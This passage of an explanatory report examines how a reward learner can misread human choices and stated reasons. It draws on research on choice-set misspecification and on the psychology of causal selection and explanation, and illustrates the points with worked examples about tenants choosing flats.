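*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies what happens when a learner is wrong about the options a person was choosing among. In its opening example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts. A shopper notices only the expensive one, which has flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

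The same mistake can happen with flats. Suppose the tenant never saw the advertisement for A, and chose B over C. If the learner thinks the tenant rejected A, it will infer that B is better than A, and so that a short commute is worth more than quiet and a balcony together, when the reverse is true. If the tenant had chosen A over B and the learner had mistaken the foil for C, the error would have done less harm, because A is better than C. When the chosen option is the best of all the options involved, the learner will reach a true conclusion whichever foil it assumes, though this choice may not support that conclusion.

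Freedman and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations. A simulated person chose the best route from a limited set and demonstrated it in a small grid containing lava, and a robot used the demonstration to infer the reward. The researchers varied the set of routes the robot assumed the person could choose from, and measured how much true reward it lost compared with a robot that knew the real set. The table gives the average loss over 24 trials of each kind. Negative numbers mean the wrong assumption helped.

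| | Assumed set too small | Assumed set too large | Sets overlap only partly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person had the best option | 0.04 | −0.04 | −0.001 |
| Person did not have the best option | not possible | 0.23 | 2.06 |

In every category the median loss was zero, so most mistakes didn't change what the robot did. The high average in the last cell comes from a few very large losses, the worst of which was 24.7. These happen when the person's choice is worse than everything else in the robot's assumed set. In one example, the person had only two bad routes to choose from and took the one with slightly less lava. All the alternatives the robot assumed were shorter and had less lava, so it inferred that the person wanted long routes through lava.

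The first two numbers in the top row cancel out, which follows from a theorem by Freedman and colleagues. They prove that the average loss is zero if the person would choose the same option from either set and each pair of sets is equally likely to occur either way round. Under these assumptions, every case in which the wrong set hurts is matched by an equally likely case, with the two sets swapped, in which it helps by the same amount.

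Freedman and colleagues suggest that learners should err towards assuming too many options, because this makes the worst category less likely. Their own examples show that assuming too many can also mislead the robot. In the peanut story, the robot goes wrong because it assumes an option that the shopper never noticed. In one simulation, the person considered only routes ending at the goal. The robot's assumed set was too large because it included a route that avoided the lava without ending at the goal, and the robot lost 0.67. The researchers chose most of the other sets at random, so the averages in the table don't show how often people overlook good options in practice.

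They also suggest that a robot could look for implausible combinations of choices and assumed options, and check them with the person. Stated reasons would make some of these combinations easier to find. If the tenant who chose B over C explains "because it is dry", the learner can tell that the foil wasn't A, which is also dry. But a reason can also make the wrong foil more convincing. Suppose the tenant chose B over a noisy, dry flat with a long commute and no balcony, "because the commute is shorter". B also has a shorter commute than A, so the reason fits the learner's mistaken belief that the tenant rejected A. The choice and the tenant's honest reason would then both seem to support the false conclusion that the commute matters more than quiet and the balcony together.

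## Why people name one difference and not another

Even when the speaker and the listener have the same foil in mind, the two options usually differ in several ways. Suppose the tenant compares A with flat D, which has a short commute but is damp and noisy and has no balcony. (Flat D and the calculations below that apply published models to new cases are this report's own additions.) A scores 9 and D scores 2. Dryness adds 6 to A's lead, quiet adds 3, and the commute subtracts 2. The tenant has two good reasons for preferring A, but may well give only one.

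Psychologists call this causal selection, the practice of treating one of several contributing factors as "the" cause. *Inferences from Causal Selection Explanation* (Navarre, 2024) gives the example that Billy ate the carrot cake because it is his favourite. A complete explanation would add that he was hungry. Most research on causal selection is about fires, games and accidents rather than preferences, so applying it to preferences about flats takes some work.

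### Abnormal causes

A match would not start a forest fire without oxygen, but people don't usually say that the oxygen caused the fire. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that people reserve the word "cause" for deliberate human acts and departures from the normal course of things, and treat everything else as a background condition. If a fire broke out in a laboratory that normally excludes oxygen, people would call the oxygen a cause.

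What counts as normal depends on the person explaining. In one of Hart and Honoré's examples, a man with a stomach ulcer gets indigestion after eating parsnips. His wife blames the parsnips and his doctor blames the ulcer. Germund Hesslow argued in 1988 that the cause people name depends on the comparison they have in mind. On that view, the wife is comparing today with days when her husband had the ulcer but felt fine, while the doctor is comparing him with other people, who can eat parsnips safely.

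Two psychological theories from 1986 developed the same idea. Hilton and Ben Slugoski proposed that people compare an event with the normal case and cite whatever the normal case lacks. When a train derails, its speed and weight may be the same as on any other day, so people cite the broken rail. In their norm theory, which deals with where the normal case comes from, Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller argued that an event brings its own alternatives to mind after it happens, and seems abnormal when those alternatives come to mind easily. People more easily imagine something unusual replaced by something usual than the reverse. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes earlier experiments by Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a fatal car crash with several necessary causes. The victim had driven through a yellow light, and the teenager who hit him was on drugs. Participants focused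 on the more abnormal causes.

These theories predict that a tenant should cite dryness where damp is common, because a dry flat then departs from the normal case. If every flat is dry, dryness is a background condition, like oxygen in a forest fire, and the tenant should leave it out.

### When people prefer the normal cause

Later experiments complicated this account. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017) distinguish two kinds of norm in *Normality and actual causal strength*. An event can be abnormal because it is rare or because it breaks a rule about what ought to happen. In a well-known study, a receptionist runs out of pens after an administrator and a professor each take one. People tend to say that the professor caused the problem if professors aren't allowed to take pens. They are less inclined to say so if professors are allowed, even though professors usually take pens in both versions.

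Icard and colleagues propose that people judge a factor C by imagining how things might have gone. If C is absent from the imagined situation, they check whether it was necessary, and if it is present, they check whether it is sufficient. Averaging over many such checks gives

strength of C = P(C absent) × necessity + P(C present) × sufficiency.

Here P is the probability of imagining C, which the theory assumes is higher for events that are more frequent or more in line with the rules. Necessity is 1 if the outcome would not have happened without C, had the other factors stayed as they were, and 0 otherwise. Sufficiency is the probability that C would bring about the outcome if the other factors could vary.

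Suppose two factors with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9 both occur, followed by the outcome.

| Rule | Factor | Necessity | Sufficiency | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome needs both | Rare (0.1) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 |
| Outcome needs both | Common (0.9) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 |
| Either suffices | Rare (0.1) | 0 | 1 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |
| Either suffices | Common (0.9) | 0 | 1 | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |

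When the outcome needs both factors, the common one scores low because it usually occurs without its rare partner and so doesn't produce the outcome. When either factor is enough, neither was necessary, since the other also occurred. Each factor's score is then its own probability, so the preference shifts from the rare factor to the common one.

Icard and colleagues tested this prediction with short stories. In one, Billy and Suzy enter a room with a motion detector. The detector goes off either when it detects one person or only when it detects two, and Billy either is or isn't allowed in the room. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that Billy caused the outcome. Across four such stories and 426 people, breaking a rule raised Billy's average rating from 3.37 to 5.61 when the outcome required both people, but lowered it from 4.18 to 3.25 when either was enough. A second experiment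 with 370 people used rare events instead of forbidden ones. Rarity raised the average rating from 4.58 to 5.58 when both events were required and lowered it from 4.67 to 3.89 when either was enough. In both experiments, the decrease was smaller than the increase.

Gerstenberg and Icard (2020), in *Expectations affect physical causation judgments*, found the same pattern without any people in the scene. As Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg describe the design in *Inference From Explanation*, participants watched animations of two balls rolling towards a third, each through its own barrier. One barrier let a ball through 80% of the time and the other only 20%. In one version, the third ball needed hits from both balls to go through a gate, and in the other, one hit was enough. After ten clips, participants saw both balls get through and chose which one better explained the outcome. They chose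 the less likely ball when both hits were needed and the more likely ball when one was enough. *Unifying inference and selection in causal attribution* reports the same reversal among 215 participants, in scenarios where people had to infer some of the events.

Ozdemir and Walker, in *Does normality influence children's causal selections?*, give an example close to a preference. Cooper enjoys coffee only with both sugar and cream, and the office always has sugar but rarely cream. When Cooper enjoys a cup with both, people tend to credit the cream. When Diane, who is happy with either, enjoys the same cup, they tend to credit the sugar. In their first experiment, which used a music box powered by spinning stars, 78% of adults chose the abnormal cause when the box needed both stars, and 79% chose the normal one when either was enough. But 31 of 32 children aged five to seven chose the normal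 cause under both rules. Many children first answered "both" and chose one only when the experimenter pressed them. Forced choices show which factor people rank first, but not how often they would leave out the other.

### Correlation across imagined alternatives

Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, explain the reversal with a single measure instead of separate checks for necessity and sufficiency. In their counterfactual effect size model, people imagine alternatives that are both likely and close to what happened. Each factor keeps its actual value with probability s, and otherwise takes a new value drawn according to how common each value is. People then judge a factor by how much it affects the outcome across these alternatives, which in simple cases is the correlation between the factor and the outcome.

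The best value of s in their experiments was 0.73. With that value, a factor that occurred despite a prior probability of 0.1 appears in about 76% of the imagined alternatives (0.73 + 0.27 × 0.1), and one with a prior of 0.9 appears in about 97%. If the outcome needs both factors, it has a correlation of about 0.95 with the rare factor and 0.28 with the common one. If either factor suffices, the correlations are about 0.14 with the rare factor and 0.49 with the common one. In both cases, the correlations rank the factors in the same order as in the table above.

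The two models make different predictions in more complicated cases, including one that resembles a weighted sum. Quillien and Lucas had people consider a game in which a player draws one ball from each of four urns and needs at least three coloured balls to win. In two of the urns, one ball in ten is coloured, and in the other two, nine in ten are. The player draws four coloured balls, so no single draw is necessary for the win, and Icard and colleagues' measure therefore gives higher scores to the likely draws. But the 37 participants rated the unlikely draws higher, by 6.45 to 5.35 on a nine-point scale, as the correlation model predicts.

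In another game, the chances of drawing a coloured ball were 5%, 50% and 95%, and the player needed two to win. When all three draws succeeded, participants rated the 50% draw highest. The correlation model predicts this because in many of the alternatives it generates, the 5% draw fails and the 95% draw succeeds, so the 50% draw decides the game. When only the 95% draw failed, participants rated the 5% draw highest. In a third game, the earlier measure correlated better with average ratings than the correlation model did (.98 against .80). Overall, these results favour Quillien and Lucas's model, but not conclusively.

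Quillien and Lucas also reanalysed data from a study of the 2020 US presidential election, in which people rated how much each state that Joe Biden won had caused his victory. Each state adds a fixed number of electoral votes to a total that has to pass a threshold. A choice between flats has a similar structure, although nobody in the study was explaining their own preference. The model predicted people's ratings well for a wide range of values of s.

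### Blame, usefulness and matching

Some researchers think people cite rule-breakers because they want to assign blame. This fits the pen study, but it doesn't explain the results with balls, or why breaking a rule makes someone seem less of a cause when either person's action alone would have been enough. Blame may still contribute. Icard and colleagues found a weaker effect of rule-breaking in the one story with a good outcome, and suggest that people may be reluctant to credit someone who behaved badly. *Following the FAD* presents evidence that two theories combining causal structure with normality don't match ordinary judgments in variations on a simple scenario, and tries to repair the theories by appealing to responsibility.

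Another theory is that people match causes to effects, citing abnormal causes for abnormal outcomes and normal causes for normal ones. This also predicts the basic reversal. If two factors have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, the outcome has a probability of 0.09 when it needs both and 0.91 when either suffices. Matching also explains some of Quillien and Lucas's results. The chance of winning the four-urn game is only about 16%, so the unlikely draws are the better match. The chance of winning the three-urn game is 50%, which matches the middle urn. But the prior chance of winning that game is the same whether or not the 95% draw succeeds, so matching can't explain why people switched to the 5% draw when the 95% draw failed.

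A third proposal is that people cite causes that someone could usefully act on. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) gives the example of a thatched house that burns down during a drought. Bob, who lives nearby and also has a thatched roof, asks why. He considers four possibilities equally likely: only thatch matters, only drought matters, a fire needs both, or either is enough. He should keep his roof only if the second is true. Citing the thatch rules that possibility out. Citing the drought instead rules out the first possibility, which leaves a one-in-three chance that he should keep his roof. The two answers are equally informative, since each rules out one possibility, but the answer about thatch is more useful because it settles whether Bob should keep his roof.

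This proposal explains why people can give different true explanations of the same event. The paper discusses an old example in which a physician attributes a road death to haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a faulty brake and a planner to tall shrubbery. Each is presumably talking to people who can use that information. Similarly, a tenant telling D's landlord why they chose A might mention the damp, which the landlord can treat, rather than the street noise. If so, the reason the tenant gives depends partly on what the listener can change, not just on what mattered most to the tenant.

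### Two reasons and a margin

In the experiments, participants are told whether an outcome needs both factors, but a tenant who compares flats by adding up the value of each feature has no such rule. Whether the tenant would still prefer the chosen flat with only one of the two differences in its favour depends on how large its disadvantages are.

Suppose two differences favour the chosen flat by a and b, where a is larger, and the rejected flat's advantages total t. If t is less than b, either difference is enough by itself. If t is between b and a, the larger difference is necessary and is enough by itself. If t is between a and a + b, both are necessary. For A and D, a is 6 (dryness) and b is 3 (quiet). The table shows what happens if D's landlord offers a rent cut worth 2 or 5 to the tenant.

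| D's advantages | Total against A | A's lead | What the preference needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short commute | 2 | 7 | Either dryness or quiet |
| Short commute, small rent cut | 4 | 5 | Dryness |
| Short commute, large rent cut | 7 | 2 | Both dryness and quiet |

With the large rent cut, Icard and colleagues' measure agrees with the older theories. In a city where 10% of flats are dry and 90% are quiet, A's dryness scores 0.99 and its quietness 0.19, so the tenant should say "because it is dry". If those percentages are swapped, the scores swap too, and the tenant should say "because it is quiet". Without the rent cut, both predictions reverse. The rent cut could therefore change the tenant's stated reason even though it has nothing to do with damp or noise. With the small rent cut, dryness scores 1 in both cities, and quietness scores no more than 0.09.

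It is also unclear which flat's features the measure should apply to. In the mostly dry, mostly noisy city, A's dryness is normal but D's damp is abnormal. With the large rent cut, a tenant who talks about A should say that it is quiet, while one who explains the same preference by talking about D should say that it is damp. A comparative reason such as "it is drier" refers to both flats. If the tenant compared two flats at random, the chance that the first would be dry and the second damp is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. The chance that the first would be quiet and the second noisy is also 0.09, so the measure doesn't favor either "drier" or "quieter".

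The reversal disappears if the tenant is explaining how good A is rather than why they chose it, because a total score has no threshold that either feature could meet on its own. In Quillien and Lucas's model, if the features vary independently, a feature's correlation with the total is its weight times its standard deviation across the imagined alternatives, divided by the standard deviation of the total. That divisor is the same for every feature. If half the flats in a city are quiet and s is 0.73, quiet's weight times its standard deviation is about 1.0.

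| Share of flats that are dry | Score for dryness | Score for quiet |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| 100% | 0 | 1.0 |

The tenant should cite dryness until about 89% of flats are dry, and quiet after that, even though dryness always has twice the weight of quiet. This is the simple prediction with weight included, so a tenant can still cite a common feature that matters a great deal over a rare one of little value.

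None of the experiments above asked people to explain their own preferences, so they don't show whether people answer as if explaining a choice or a score. The two interpretations agree when the margin is so narrow that the preference depends on both differences, as with the large rent cut, but they can differ when the chosen option is preferred by a wide margin.

### Differences that are easy to compare

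The way people compare options also affects which differences they mention. In 1995, Arthur Markman and Douglas Medin distinguished alignable differences, where both options have a value on the same dimension, from nonalignable ones, where one option has a feature with no counterpart in the other. They asked people to choose between video games and justify their choices. The justifications contained more alignable differences than nonalignable ones.

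Noise and commuting time are alignable, because every flat has some amount of each. A balcony is more like a unique feature, although someone could treat it as an amount of outdoor space. This may help explain the earlier case of someone who gives quiet a weight of 0.1 and a balcony 0.9, but says they prefer A because it is quieter. They may mention noise because it is easy to compare, even though it matters less to them than the balcony.

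People also tend to ignore whatever the options share. Kahneman and Tversky showed this in 1979 with a two-stage game. Players had a 75% chance of leaving with nothing at the first stage. Before the game began, they had to choose what they would receive if they reached the second stage, either 3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of 4,000. Most people (78%) chose the certain 3,000. Over the whole game, the options amount to a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, and when the researchers presented those odds directly, 65% chose the chance of 4,000. People apparently ignored the first stage because it was the same for both options.

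Cancelling is harmless when the reward is a weighted sum, but it can mislead people when features interact, as with double glazing on a loud street. Cancelling could also explain why the tenant doesn't mention dryness when asked about A and B, since they may not have thought about it when choosing.

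## What listeners can infer from the choice of explanation

If speakers select causes predictably, a listener can learn something from which cause they select. Kirfel and colleagues illustrate this with a flatmate, Suzy, who has applied to medical school and needs to pass two tests, anatomy and physiology. You remember that she knows one subject well and the other badly, but not which is which. She then tells you, "I got into med school because I passed anatomy!" You can now infer that anatomy was probably her weak subject, although she hasn't said so.

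To reach that conclusion, you can ask what Suzy would have said in each situation. When an outcome needs two causes, people tend to cite the more surprising one. She would therefore probably have mentioned anatomy if that was her weak subject, and physiology if it wasn't. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability:

P(anatomy weak | she cites anatomy) = P(she cites anatomy | anatomy weak) × P(anatomy weak) / P(she cites anatomy).

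Suppose people cite the surprising cause 89% of the time, and you initially thought the two situations equally likely. The probability that anatomy was her weak subject is then (0.89 × 0.5) / (0.89 × 0.5 + 0.11 × 0.5), or 0.89. If a hazy memory had made you 80% confident that anatomy was her strong subject, her remark would still make you 67% confident that it was her weak one.

The conclusion depends on knowing that she needed both passes. If either pass alone had been enough, the same remark would suggest that anatomy was her strong subject, because in such cases people tend to cite the more expected cause.

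### Working backwards from an explanation

Kirfel and colleagues tested whether people reason this way. In their first experiment, 154 participants (after exclusions) watched an animation of either the rolling balls or the office with a motion detector, and chose which of two causes explained the outcome. They then saw a similar scene. This time they knew whether the outcome needed both causes, but not which cause was abnormal, meaning unlikely in the ball version and forbidden in the office version. Ben, a fictional participant who had seen everything, had cited one of the causes, and the real participants had to infer from his explanation which cause was abnormal.

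When giving their own explanations, people cited the abnormal cause in 89% of cases when the outcome needed both causes, and in 32% when either was enough. Their inferences about Ben followed the same pattern. They rated the cause he cited on a scale from 0 (definitely normal) to 100 (definitely abnormal), and the average was 84.6 when the outcome needed both causes and 41.4 when either was enough. Whether "abnormal" meant unlikely or forbidden made no detectable difference.

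In the second experiment, 143 participants knew which cause was abnormal and judged from Ben's explanation whether the outcome needed both causes. On a scale where 100 meant it definitely did, they averaged 74.1 when Ben cited the abnormal cause and 27.3 when he cited the normal one. When giving their own explanations, participants cited the abnormal cause 87% of the time if both causes were needed and 33% if either was enough.

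If the two rules are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives 0.87 / (0.87 + 0.33), or about 73%, when Ben cites the abnormal cause, which is very close to participants' average answer. For the normal cause, the prediction should be 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.67), or 16%, because people cited that cause 13% of the time under one rule and 67% under the other. Kirfel and colleagues mistakenly give 27.5%, which makes the match with participants' answers look excellent. Participants drew the right kind of conclusion from the normal cause but were less confident than Bayes' rule predicts.

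The participants also differed in their own explanations. Of the 143, 80 switched from the abnormal cause to the normal one when either was enough, 44 always cited the abnormal cause, 16 always cited the normal one, and 3 switched the opposite way. Ben's choice of cause moved the average answer by 59 points among the 80 switchers, but by only about 31 points among people who always cited the same kind of cause.

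Kirfel and colleagues suggest that listeners imagine what they themselves would have said. The differences between the groups support this, although everyone had just explained a similar scene, which may have encouraged them to use their own answer as a guide. The formula doesn't clearly predict the size of the difference, however. The paper illustrates it with assumed citation rates for the switchers and for those who always cite the abnormal cause, but repeats the earlier mistake. Corrected, those rates predict a shift of about 50 points for both groups. (The corrections are this report's own.)

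This reasoning works even if the speaker's habits aren't sensible. Kirfel and colleagues point out that if everyone had the opposite preferences, listeners who knew this could learn just as much. But the listener does need to know the speaker's habits, and 63 of the 143 participants didn't follow the majority pattern.

### When true explanations make people worse

Listeners in those experiments had only two possibilities to consider. Navarre, Konuk and colleagues (2024) gave people a harder problem in *Functional Rule Inference from Causal Selection Explanations*. Their 298 participants played a game in which each round drew one ball from each of four urns. The chance of a coloured ball was 90% for urn A, 60% for B, 40% for C and 10% for D. Under a hidden rule, the player won with coloured balls from both A and D, or with a coloured ball from C, so urn B was irrelevant.

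All participants saw the same ten rounds, which contained only four combinations of draws. One group saw only the rounds. A second group also received an explanation of each result, which cited the cause that two models of causal selection ranked highest. This was C alone for three of the four combinations and C and D together for the fourth. A third group received explanations that cited other contributing causes. Participants then predicted the result of all 16 possible combinations.

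The researchers also built a Bayesian model of the task. It starts with all 65,536 possible rules for assigning a win or a loss to each of the 16 combinations, and gives higher probability to rules that involve fewer urns. Each observed round eliminates the rules that contradict it. For each remaining rule, the model calculates how likely a speaker who knew that rule would be to give the explanation. It scores every possible explanation with Quillien and Lucas's measure, squares the scores, and divides each square by the sum of the squares. Rules under which the speaker would have been likely to give the explanation become more probable.

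| What people received | Correct predictions out of 16 | Model's expected score | Model's ranking of the true rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds and selected explanations | 12.76 | 11.65 | 14th |
| Rounds only | 11.93 | 10.00 | 67th |
| Rounds and unselected explanations | 11.01 | 10.36 | 952nd on average |

Selected explanations helped people get only about one more prediction right out of 16. Few people found the full rule. A common answer was that only C mattered, both among people who saw selected explanations and among those who saw no explanations. That rule gets 14 of the 16 combinations right, and the Bayesian model also ranked it first in both conditions. The selected explanations may have helped mainly by pointing people towards C.

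The third group did worse than people who received no explanations at all, possibly because they expected an explanation to cite the main cause. Suppose the balls from A, C and D are all coloured, and someone says that you won because of A. A contributed to one way of winning, but C was enough by itself. If you assume that the speaker chose the most important cause, you will favour rules in which A matters more than it does. The statement is true, but it misleads you because the speaker didn't choose the cause in the way you expected.

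Not all the unselected explanations were clearly true, though. In one round, the balls from A and C were coloured and the ball from D was not. Participants in the third group were told that they had won because of A and C, but A had no effect on that result without a coloured ball from D. Some of the harm may have come from explanations like this rather than from a failure to select the main cause.

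The Bayesian model doesn't fully account for the harm either. Unselected explanations slightly raised the model's expected score compared with seeing the rounds alone, whereas people's scores fell. The model's score could rise even though these explanations pushed the true rule far down its ranking, because a wrong rule may still predict most combinations correctly.

In *Causal Explanations and Continuous Computation*, Konuk uses this discrepancy to argue that listeners simply pay more attention to the causes they hear about, and so learn more about those causes from each example, rather than working out why the speaker chose them. Attention to A would then distract people from C. Konuk also argues that after hearing "you lost because of C and D", a listener reasoning about the speaker should have rejected the rule that only C matters. That argument is weaker, since the Bayesian model still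 ranked the C rule first.

Attention can't easily explain the experiments with Ben. When he cited a ball, participants drew opposite conclusions about the rule depending on whether that ball had been likely to get through. They had no further examples to learn from, so paying more attention to the ball wouldn't have told them whether the outcome needed both balls. Attention and inference may both play a role, with attention mattering more when people have to learn a complicated rule over several rounds.

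True explanations can also be very helpful without being carefully selected. In *Show and tell*, Nam, Hughes and colleagues asked 156 people to work out which components of a three-part device activated which others. A robot gave some of them explanations such as "B activated because A activated" or "C activated, but not because A activated". Guessing would get 33% of the connections right. After ten rounds, people who saw only which components had activated got 43.6% right, those who received only explanations got 70.6%, and those who received both got 66.7%.

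There are at least two possible reasons these explanations helped while the unselected ones about urns did harm. The robot's statements revealed the direction of causation, which is hard to learn from seeing two components light up together. The researchers had also told participants that the robot was truthful but not necessarily as informative as possible, so participants had less reason to infer anything from which explanation it chose. By contrast, Navarre and colleagues used practice examples that gave no indication of how they would select the explanations.

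The robot's explanations may have been too persuasive. For 48 of the 53 people who received both explanations and observations, a model that ignored the observations predicted their answers better than one that used both. Nam and colleagues suggest that guaranteeing the explanations were truthful may have encouraged this.

### A model of the conversation

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard develop a general theory of these inferences in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*. They begin with a literal listener, who hears that something happened because of C, rules out every situation in which C wasn't a cause, and keeps the relative probabilities of the remaining situations the same. A speaker who knows the true situation predicts what this listener would do after each possible explanation, and tends to choose the one that would lead to the best result. A pragmatic listener knows that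 the speaker chooses this way, and uses the choice to infer which situation is likely to be the true one.

If w is a situation and m an explanation, then

speaker: P(m | w) ∝ exp(β · [U(m, w) − cost(m)])

pragmatic listener: P(w | m) ∝ P(w) · P(m | w),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". U is the payoff the literal listener would get after hearing m, and the cost reflects the effort of saying and understanding it. The speaker's formula has the same form as the earlier one for choosing among options, with β again standing for reliability, but the options are now things to say.

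In one of the paper's examples, Bob arrives late to meet Alice and Charlie, and Charlie is cross. Bob also forgot Charlie's birthday last week. He thinks two explanations are equally likely: his lateness alone made Charlie cross, or it took both failings. When Charlie leaves the room, Bob asks Alice why Charlie is cross, and she says, "because you were late."

The literal listener learns nothing from Alice's answer, because lateness is a cause in both situations. But Bob wants to know whether to apologise for the birthday as well. Suppose the right apology is worth 1 to him and the wrong one −1. Mentioning the birthday would have helped him if it mattered, but would have led him to make the wrong apology if it didn't. With β = 1 and no penalty for any answer, her answer therefore raises the probability that only the lateness mattered from 50% to 73%, and with β = 3 it rises to 95%. The paper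 usually assumes that speakers always pick the best option, in which case Bob can be certain that only the lateness mattered.

An influential earlier definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl requires an explanation to give the listener a fact they didn't already know. That would disqualify Alice's answer, since Bob knows he was late. Harding and colleagues instead measure how good an explanation is by how much it improves the listener's expected payoff. This measure is negative when the listener would have been better off without an explanation, as seems to have been the case for people in the third group of the urn experiment.

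The cost term helps explain why speakers leave out causes that the listener would assume anyway. In another example, Bob asks his flatmate Alice why his milk is gone. Their other two flatmates, Charlie and Dana, have both drunk some. Dana does this nine days in ten and Charlie one day in ten, independently. If Alice names only Charlie, the literal listener is still 90% confident that Dana drank some too, so Alice gains little by adding Dana's name.

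A speaker often doesn't know what the listener will use an explanation for. For such cases, the paper proposes a game in which the listener picks one factor and scores a point in each possible situation where changing it would change the outcome. Suppose one factor occurs 10% of the time and the other 90%. If the outcome needs both, changing the rare factor makes a difference whenever the common one is present, so it scores 0.9 on average, while the common factor scores 0.1. If either is enough, the scores swap. A helpful speaker should therefore cite the rare factor when both are needed and the common one when either is enough, as people usually do. The paper derives these patterns from invented examples rather than an experiment, so it shows only that usefulness could produce people's habits.

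### Explaining with causes that nobody saw

Speakers sometimes have to infer the causes they cite. In *Unifying inference and selection in singular causal explanation*, Droop, Quillien and Bramley showed 284 people situations in which some causes were hidden. In one, a contestant on a cookery show passes if they finish a main course or a dessert in time and the judge likes it. Participants could see which dishes the contestant had finished but not which ones the judge had liked, and chose one of eight explanations for the result.

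Participants cited a hidden factor 61% of the time, although only half of the options mentioned one. Droop and colleagues suggest that citing a hidden factor spares the listener from having to infer what happened, but they call the idea speculative, and the participants weren't explaining anything to a real listener. A model that combined inference about hidden causes with Quillien and Lucas's selection measure predicted people's choices fairly well, with a correlation of .74. Removing the selection measure raised the correlation to .78, while removing the inference made the fit worse. Even so, when people cited a visible cause, they tended to pick the rarer one. The later experiment in *Unifying inference and selection in causal attribution* also found signs of both inference and selection.

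If people do favour hidden causes, a listener shouldn't assume that a speaker cited something because it was unusual. A tenant might mention quiet but not the balcony because the photographs already show the balcony. In that case, the choice of reason reflects what the listener could see and is weaker evidence of what the tenant values.

### From outcomes to values

All these experiments concern physical events or outcomes that follow a stated rule. *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (2025) comes a little closer to people's reasons. Participants watched a character collect keys hidden in boxes to reach a goal, then ranked statements about what the character believed was in the boxes. The best single predictor of their rankings was how much a belief had caused the character's actions, ahead of how accurate or informative the statement was. This suggests that similar principles apply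 when people explain behaviour by what someone thinks, although the participants were explaining someone else's beliefs, not their own preferences.

The basic inference applies to any subject. If a tenant would be more likely to say "because it is quieter" under some weights than others, hearing it is evidence for those weights. The experiments also suggest caution, because a listener who misjudges how the speaker selects reasons can draw false conclusions from true statements. The percentages are less likely to apply to tenants, because the participants knew exactly what had happened and chose between two prepared explanations, whereas a tenant can say anything and may be mistaken about their own reasons.

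A reward learner also starts with less information than the listeners in these studies. Participants in the experiments with Ben knew either the rule or which cause was abnormal. Suppose a listener knows neither and considers all four combinations equally likely. (This calculation and the next are this report's own.) At the citation rates from the second experiment, hearing one cause cited leaves the probability that the outcome needed both causes at 50%, and raises the probability that the cited cause was abnormal from 50% to only 60%. The listener learns more about how the two are linked. There is now a 77% chance that either the outcome needed both causes and the cited one was abnormal, or either cause was enough and the cited one was normal. The learner faces a similar difficulty with flats, because whether a preference needed both dryness and quiet depends on the weights it is trying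 to learn.

The learner would also need to know what the tenant considers normal. Suppose the tenant is choosing between A and the damp, noisy flat D, and cites whichever feature scores higher on Quillien and Lucas's measure as a cause of how good A is. Suppose also that half the flats the tenant has in mind are quiet. If 10% of all the flats they have in mind are dry, "because it is dry" implies that dryness has at least 0.8 times the weight of quiet. If 90% are dry, it implies at least 2.1 times. The tenant may be thinking of this city, the last one they lived in, or the five flats they saw this week, so the learner could draw the wrong conclusion even with perfect statistics about the local housing market.

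What a listener can infer also depends on the speaker's purpose. Alice's answer was informative because she knew what Bob was deciding. A tenant who doesn't know why the learner is asking might give the kind of reason they would give a partner or a landlord. The learner can reduce this uncertainty by saying it will use the answer to find other flats for the tenant.

Harding and colleagues also assume that the listener already knows which factors might matter and is only unsure how they are related. When the listener is learning about values, a reason may be most useful if it reveals a factor the listener didn't know about. If the learner's description of each flat doesn't include noise, it can infer from "because it is quieter" that a feature is missing. It can't represent that feature by adjusting the weights it already has.

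## From a difference in one case to a value that holds in general

Suppose the tenant's reply is sincere and correct, and quietness really did make the difference between A and B. A reward learner still has to predict choices between flats the tenant has never seen, so it needs to know what quiet is worth in general. The argument that would get it there has three premises:

1. The tenant prefers A to B because A is quieter.
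2. If so, quietness counted in A's favour in that comparison.
3. A feature that counts in an option's favour in one comparison counts by the same amount in every comparison where the other option lacks it.

It follows that quietness favours every quiet flat over every noisy one, and always by the same amount.

The inference starts from the tenant's reply, and the step to "counted in A's favour" just applies the difference reading. Nothing in the reply supports the further claim that a feature counts equally in every case, which is a claim about how features combine. That claim is automatically true when the reward is a weighted sum, so a learner that assumes a weighted sum has accepted it before hearing the reply.

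### A tenant who wants quiet only in a dry flat

Imagine a second tenant, who works at home in the evenings and sleeps through anything. They would work in the library if their flat were damp, so noise there wouldn't bother them. Quiet is worth 3 to them in a dry flat and nothing in a damp one, and their other weights are the same as the first tenant's. (The second tenant and this section's calculations about flats are this report's own.)

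| Flat | Worth to the first tenant | Worth to the second tenant |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 |
| B | 8 | 8 |
| A, if it were damp | 3 | 0 |
| B, if it were damp | 2 | 2 |

Both tenants choose A over B with probability 0.73, and both can truthfully say "because it is quieter". Both would have preferred B if A had not been quieter. But if both flats were damp, the first tenant would still be more likely to choose A, while the second would choose B with probability 0.88. A learner that assumed the reason held in general would wrongly predict that the second tenant would prefer A when both flats were damp.

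More comparisons between dry flats wouldn't help, because the two tenants choose the same dry flats. The mistake matters only when the learner has heard reasons about one kind of flat and starts recommending another, so it would never matter in a city with no damp flats.

### Complete reasons and enabling conditions

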